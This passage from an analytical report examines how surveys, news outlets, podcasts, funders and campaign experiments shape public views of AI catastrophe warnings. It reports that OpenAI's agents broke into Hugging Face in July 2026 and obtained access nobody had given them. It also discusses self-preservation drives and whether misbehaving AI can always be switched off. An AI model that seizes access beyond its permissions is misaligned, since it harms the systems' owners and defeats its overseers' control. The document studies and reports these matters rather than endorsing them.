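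Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

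| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

These averages come from only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. The 0.3-point difference between academics and industry staff on whether the risks are overstated has a margin of error of about 0.7, so it is not evidence that working in industry makes people complacent. The safety researchers clearly differ from both groups, but they may have chosen their work because they were already worried.

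The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Field asked how well respondents knew "scalable oversight", a term for methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they have not read the research, rather than because they disagree with it.

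Only 23% of respondents, about 26 people, knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% represents four people. The 26-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the statement, because their answers add up to nine and a single "agree" would have brought the total to at least ten. If all seven were among those 26 people, four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. The gap would then shrink to 20 points, with a margin of error of about 21, so chance alone might explain it.

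Even a solid correlation would not show that reading safety research makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read it, and people who enjoy philosophical arguments may be more likely to read it and be convinced by it. A sceptic could also reverse Field's reasoning and attribute worry to a lack of knowledge, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Familiarity also explains little of the variation. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bostrom's argument about self-preservation, had a correlation of –0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between respondents.

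Field also tested whether reading changes people's opinions. Participants read one of four short texts chosen at random, including a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This result leaves Field's explanation open, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and reading a passage for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

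Beliefs about AI also varied with what people wanted from it. Those who thought developers should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon gave the statement that we can always turn AI off an average of 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build it gave 1.8. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. It is reasonable to want a technology sooner if you think you can switch it off, but people may also persuade themselves that they can because they want it.

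Many respondents held views between the two clusters. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

### AI as a normal technology

Whether researchers expect AGI predicts what they worry about better than where they work does. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% thought AGI was inevitable. About 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. People who do not expect AGI have little reason to fear it, but those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

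Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products well are separate steps, and that the last is usually slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect hospitals and courts to be slow to hand decisions to AI, partly because mistakes there can do serious harm.

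Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from what people give it the power to do. They would limit its permissions, monitor it and strengthen the defences of whatever it might attack. They are wary of restricting who may build advanced models, because that would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society exposed if those few failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view can appeal to both the left and the right. David Sacks shares their dislike of concentrated control, and critics on the left share their interest in how companies use AI today. People who hold the view can also accept that Claude Mythos was very good at hacking without expecting a catastrophe. British officials judged that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, which supports the view. The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with it, because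 OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had contained the agents badly, but their approach depends on companies containing such systems well.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with forecasters who expect much faster change, including Daniel Kokotajlo. They agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

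People who expect faster change reply that slow adoption by hospitals and factories will not hold back AI that does AI research, because labs can use it immediately. Claude, for example, already writes most of its own code. Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems to themselves.

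Research has bottlenecks too. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 spent on coding and analysis and 30 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 37 days, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take 30 days. But if AI also designed better experiments that ran in 10 days, the project would take 17 days, which is almost six times as fast. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much of AI research will stay slow, and measurements inside the labs could help settle this.

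Narayanan has also helped make such disagreements easier to test. He co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a panel of 339 experts who make precise forecasts about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round, when panel members revised their expectations, including for a scenario of rapid progress. If the organisers compared forecasters' accuracy with their politics, employers and shareholdings, they could find out whether any of these leads experts to misjudge how fast AI is changing.

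## How media and commentary shape the judgement

Few voters read a system card or a risk report. Most hear about a safety claim from a headline, a podcast or a clip on social media, after a journalist or host has decided which claim to report, whom to quote and how much to say about the speaker's motives.

### How coverage can change a judgement

Editors first choose which claims to report. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) observed that some of the most extreme views of AI risk reached the masses after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He explained that "fear sells" because it is the simplest story to tell. Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate spread much more widely than his opinion that present models posed little risk. People who heard only the estimate could easily have thought he was talking about the chatbots they already used.

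A reporter can write about the evidence for a warning or about the company's motive for giving it. In the earlier worked example, A thought a lab would raise a false alarm 10% of the time and B thought 60%, so the same warning increased A's worry much more than B's. A story about Anthropic's share sale could lead a reader like A to expect false alarms as often as B does. A story about an independent tester finding the same danger would make both of them more worried, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

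A reporter's choice of experts matters because they disagree widely. Roman Yampolskiy considers catastrophe nearly certain, while Yann LeCun considers it practically impossible. Many reporters ask the companies. Nielsen (2024), in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*, wrote that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that journalists often take claims about the technology "at face value". Bode, in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, mocks stories that repeat an executive's claims without context or challenge. Such stories can make weak warnings or weak reassurances look strong.

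Coverage can also link a claim to a political party. Political scientists use the term "source cue" for information about who supports an idea, and "elite cue" when it comes from politicians and prominent commentators. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, summarises John Zaller's theory that people take many of their political views from such elites instead of working through the issues themselves. The cues tend to have more effect when an issue is complex or people know little about it, and both are true of AI.

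*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than others to want AI systems moderated, for example to make them safer or less biased, which matched what their parties' leaders were saying. But people also choose a party because they already share its values, so the match doesn't prove that the leaders persuaded anyone.

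### What outlets of different leanings report

Few large studies compare how left-wing and right-wing outlets cover AI risk. In August 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality* still described large-scale research on AI discourse as "relatively small". Earlier results conflict. A British study from 2018 found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy, but a study of British headlines a few years later found no strong polarisation.

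Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide the most detailed American evidence in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every harm the articles mentioned, and sorted the harms into seven categories. Their American sample contained 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, which they grouped by political leaning using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. They applied a similar method to 16,312 articles from 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025).

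| Risk mentioned | Sample | Articles in left-biased outlets | Articles in right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | United States | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | United States | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | United States | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | United States | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| Existential risk | 27 countries | 6.8% | 9.1% |
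| Environmental harm | 27 countries | 2.4% | 0.7% |

Two outlets can give a topic equal space and tell their readers opposite things about it. Outlets on the right wrote more about discrimination than outlets on the left, but they meant something different by it. They complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's training data disadvantaged conservatives. Outlets on the left described mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. When they covered misuse, outlets on the right feared a government that would "make AI woke", while those on the left feared AI that would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

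In the American articles about safety failures, Allaham and colleagues also found that left-biased outlets presented AI as too weak, writing about unreliable systems with "crude guardrails", while right-biased outlets presented it as too strong, writing about lost control and extinction. That fits the left's complaint that talk of extinction is hype, and it contradicts the idea that the right-wing press simply dismisses the danger. But the researchers illustrated this difference with examples and did not count how often each kind of story appeared.

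The gap on existential risk in the international sample is small, and geography may explain part of it. European outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.0% of their articles, against 7.2% for the whole sample. Right-biased outlets published 12.1% of the European articles and left-biased ones only 2.5%, so the more frequent mentions in Europe would have raised the figure for the right more than for the left. Allaham and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's work with that of human coders and found that it had put 14.6% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category.

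Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-biased outlets, and a few busy websites could have supplied many of them. The researchers also couldn't read articles behind paywalls, which excluded much of the work of subscription newspapers. More importantly, they recorded which risks an article mentioned, but not whether the writer believed the warning or suspected the person who gave it. An article that mentions extinction may do so to ridicule the idea. The articles also stop in October 2024, a year before David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of how outlets have treated the labs' warnings since then.

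### Two columns about Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it made a claim that outsiders could test, but many commentators wrote about it before anyone had finished testing it. Friedman (2026) put aside a New York Times column on the war with Iran to write *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*. He wrote that "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated", at least in this area. If the model became widely available, he wrote, every criminal, terrorist organisation and small country would be able to hack "any major infrastructure system".

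Anthropic had not claimed that Mythos Preview could take over any power grid. Finding flaws in every major operating system and browser is alarming but doesn't mean that a model can do that, and Mythos Preview failed the AI Security Institute's industrial test, though a newer version sometimes passed it. Anita Chabria of the Los Angeles Times exaggerated in the same way, writing in *Wipe out a 'civilization'?* that the model could hack into just about any computer "no matter how secure".

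Friedman also treated Anthropic's restraint as evidence, and his column ran in The San Juan Daily Star under the headline *Anthropic's restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (2026). The restraint deserved some weight as a costly signal, but much less than a test result.

Newport complained that Friedman had alarmed millions of readers about an ability that was not new. He pointed to a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, and to Anthropic's earlier statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones. Readers of the column told Newport they thought the skill had emerged unexpectedly in Mythos. Newport was right about this, and the column would have been less frightening but just as interesting if it had included the history.

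Newport was less careful with the evidence that suited him. He cited an experiment by the security company AISLE, then said the chief executive of Hugging Face had obtained similar results. A reader pointed out in the comments that the chief executive was only describing AISLE's experiment, so Newport had counted it twice, and that Newport had not mentioned that AISLE showed its models the faulty code. Newport also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, but the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network contradicted this.

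He concluded that readers should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent had checked them. This is good advice for readers who can wait a few weeks, as long as they ignore the claims rather than assume the opposite. It's worse advice for a bank's head of security, who may have to repair software before the checks are finished.

The positions these columns take don't always follow their publishers' politics. In June the New York Times, which had published Friedman, ran an opinion piece by Newport criticising a new Anthropic report on self-improving AI, according to West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). Some journalists took a position between Friedman's and Newport's. In *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, Albergotti (2026) called Mythos and a competing OpenAI model a step up in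 capability, after conversations in Washington with "people who know what they're talking about and some who don't".

### Podcasts and newsletters

Podcast hosts and newsletter writers often take part in the disputes they discuss. On *All-In*, which Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya host with others, Gavin Baker repeated the rumour about Anthropic becoming the world's only private company. One of the hosts had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Steve Bannon uses *War Room* to campaign against the technology billionaires whom *All-In* tends to defend, and his correspondent Joe Allen signed the November statement against Anthropic.

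*All-In* and *War Room* both support Trump, but they give their listeners opposite cues about AI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the underlying division between technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, with allies in Congress such as Ted Cruz, and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson. A pollster who records only party affiliation will miss the difference between Republicans who follow *All-In* and those who follow *War Room*, which may be one reason party predicts opinions about AI risk so poorly.

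The left is similarly divided. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna ridicule the warnings on their podcast, while a host of *Pod Save America*, a programme popular with Democrats, wrote in September 2026 that he took the warnings of people who build the technology very seriously. Sharp replied in his newsletter that the host had it "precisely backwards". He suggested treating people at the frontier labs as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He based much of his case on their character and background, calling them zealous and "profoundly secular", with little experience of life outside San Francisco's technology industry. Those traits might be a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but they are not evidence about whether an AI agent broke into a particular computer.

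The effect of these programmes on opinion would be hard to measure, because people choose hosts they already agree with. If *War Room* listeners fear AI more than *All-In* listeners do, Bannon may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen his programme because they already feared AI.

### Johnston's study of the backlash

Within days of Coxon's resignation, some of the coverage turned from his warning to his background. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Coxon had feared AI before joining OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called the fear "heartfelt" but the publicity "well orchestrated" by effective altruists.

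Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with outside organisations. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Only the claim about Soares would suggest planning, because a firm could have started booking Coxon's interviews after his post became famous. Lambert thought Coxon had "stumbled into" the uproar. None of these accounts is evidence of whether Coxon was right about superintelligence.

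In an article of 25 September 2026, Tyler Johnston described how he had studied the people making such accusations. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been in use for some time but became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

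Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts had produced and amplified much of the backlash. The network included the White House, *All-In*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. The White House had reposted a Pentagon account's claim that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype.

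Johnston founded The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies and publicises their failings, so he belongs to the side the accounts were attacking. He acknowledged that many well-funded groups were also trying to spread warnings about AI, and wrote that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

He searched for accounts promoting the backlash and then looked for their ties to the industry, so his figures don't show what share of all criticism came from people with such ties. He had no matching sample of Coxon's supporters, so the figures also don't show that the critics were better organised. The sudden rise in posts is weak evidence of coordination, because people post more about a subject in the week it dominates the news. He also didn't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

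Payments or copied wording would be better evidence of coordination than similar timing, which is easier to explain as coincidence. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. However, influencers also copy one another without being paid.

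### Who pays for advocacy and journalism

The evidence is clearer that the industry pays for some political messages. *The Influence Machine* reports that Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, from donors including Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, paid lifestyle influencers to promote its views, and their audiences could not see who had paid. Innovation Council Action, which has Sacks's blessing, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

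The deregulatory right replies that the other side has been buying influence for longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously, and that some of the people they supported later took jobs in AI labs, universities and the federal government. On this view, when an official hears the same warning from a think tank, a professor and a lab, all three warnings may trace back to the same group of donors.

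The most specific counter-charge is against Humans First, a campaign to persuade conservatives to support AI regulation. Its co-founder is a *War Room* correspondent, and Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed its founding document. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that the effective altruist left created the campaign and disguised it to appeal to conservatives, and names the two people who incorporated it. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the Dossier's writer, Jordan Schachtel, called the campaign a "Trojan horse" founded by members of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that later organised the statement against Anthropic.

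If Schachtel is right about the founders, conservatives have reason to ask what else Humans First wants, but its supporters may still be sincere. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes a protest against data centres in New Jersey, which a resident, Renee Spaziani, helped organise after seeing a Facebook advertisement. She knew nothing about the campaigner behind it, who had helped organise the events of 6 January 2021, and said, "My focus is on opposing the data center". Like her, the unpaid critics in Johnston's sample may have had their own reasons.

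Both sides also fund journalism. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, promised to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Its first grant gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*).

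OpenAI has given American newsrooms almost as much. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) puts its cash grants at $25 million over the last few years, making OpenAI the largest corporate supporter of American journalism, while Anthropic had given nothing. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, doesn't think newsrooms should reject donors for their politics, but he urged caution about OpenAI.

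The two kinds of grant might affect coverage differently. Tarbell pays specifically for reporting on AI, so it could increase the number of stories about AI risk even if it never interferes with one. OpenAI supports newsrooms more generally, and editors might hesitate to offend a donor. To test for either effect, researchers could compare how newsrooms covered AI before and after their grants, using similar newsrooms that received no grant as a control.

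### What messages do to audiences

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on political messages about AI, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to read a statement by an invented politician. An optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. A control group read no statement.

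In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly affected people who started with the opposite opinion. For example, the optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology.

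Participants could also choose to support an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition, and the pessimistic one made no significant difference. Among those who chose a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced one by 3.9 and 6.1 points respectively. The researchers counted this as a fall in polarisation, by which they meant the distance between optimists and pessimists, not the partisan gap. But the statements increased polarisation in some groups, including people over 65 and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI.

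When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. If the four groups were about equal in size, a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's original effect if it had persisted, but it could have missed the optimistic statement's. One short statement is also a poor test of how hearing a podcast every week affects someone's views.

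The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, tested warnings of catastrophe and other messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and that jobs and children were the most effective. They thought people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Coxon's posts about extinction still reached an enormous audience ten months later, but Trippenbach and colleagues had expected such messages to attract attention, and doubted only that attention would lead people to act.

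A real incident may make the danger from AI easier to imagine. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately. The first script argued that catastrophe was a serious possibility because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

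For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the account had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives became "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation, though they preferred specific measures to more rules in general. In the first round, participants had supported measures such as government testing and a "kill switch" whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

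Discounting would explain this result well, because listeners can put an executive's warning down to self-interest but do not have to take an executive's word for a break-in that has already happened. However, Engagious did not publish the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It removed a claim that AI makes people dumber, and added a claim that AI is dehumanising and an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a different set of participants, could have contributed. Engagious was also looking for the most persuasive case for safety rules, so its report reads as advice to campaigners and is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

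Neither study tested what happens when a lab's warning becomes associated with a political party. Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician and wrote about jobs, while Engagious changed both the evidence and the speaker at once. Verasight's experiment with Bernie Sanders's name came closer, but it concerned a plan for public ownership. Nobody knows whether the Hugging Face story would have persuaded the same conservatives if they had heard it from Sanders.
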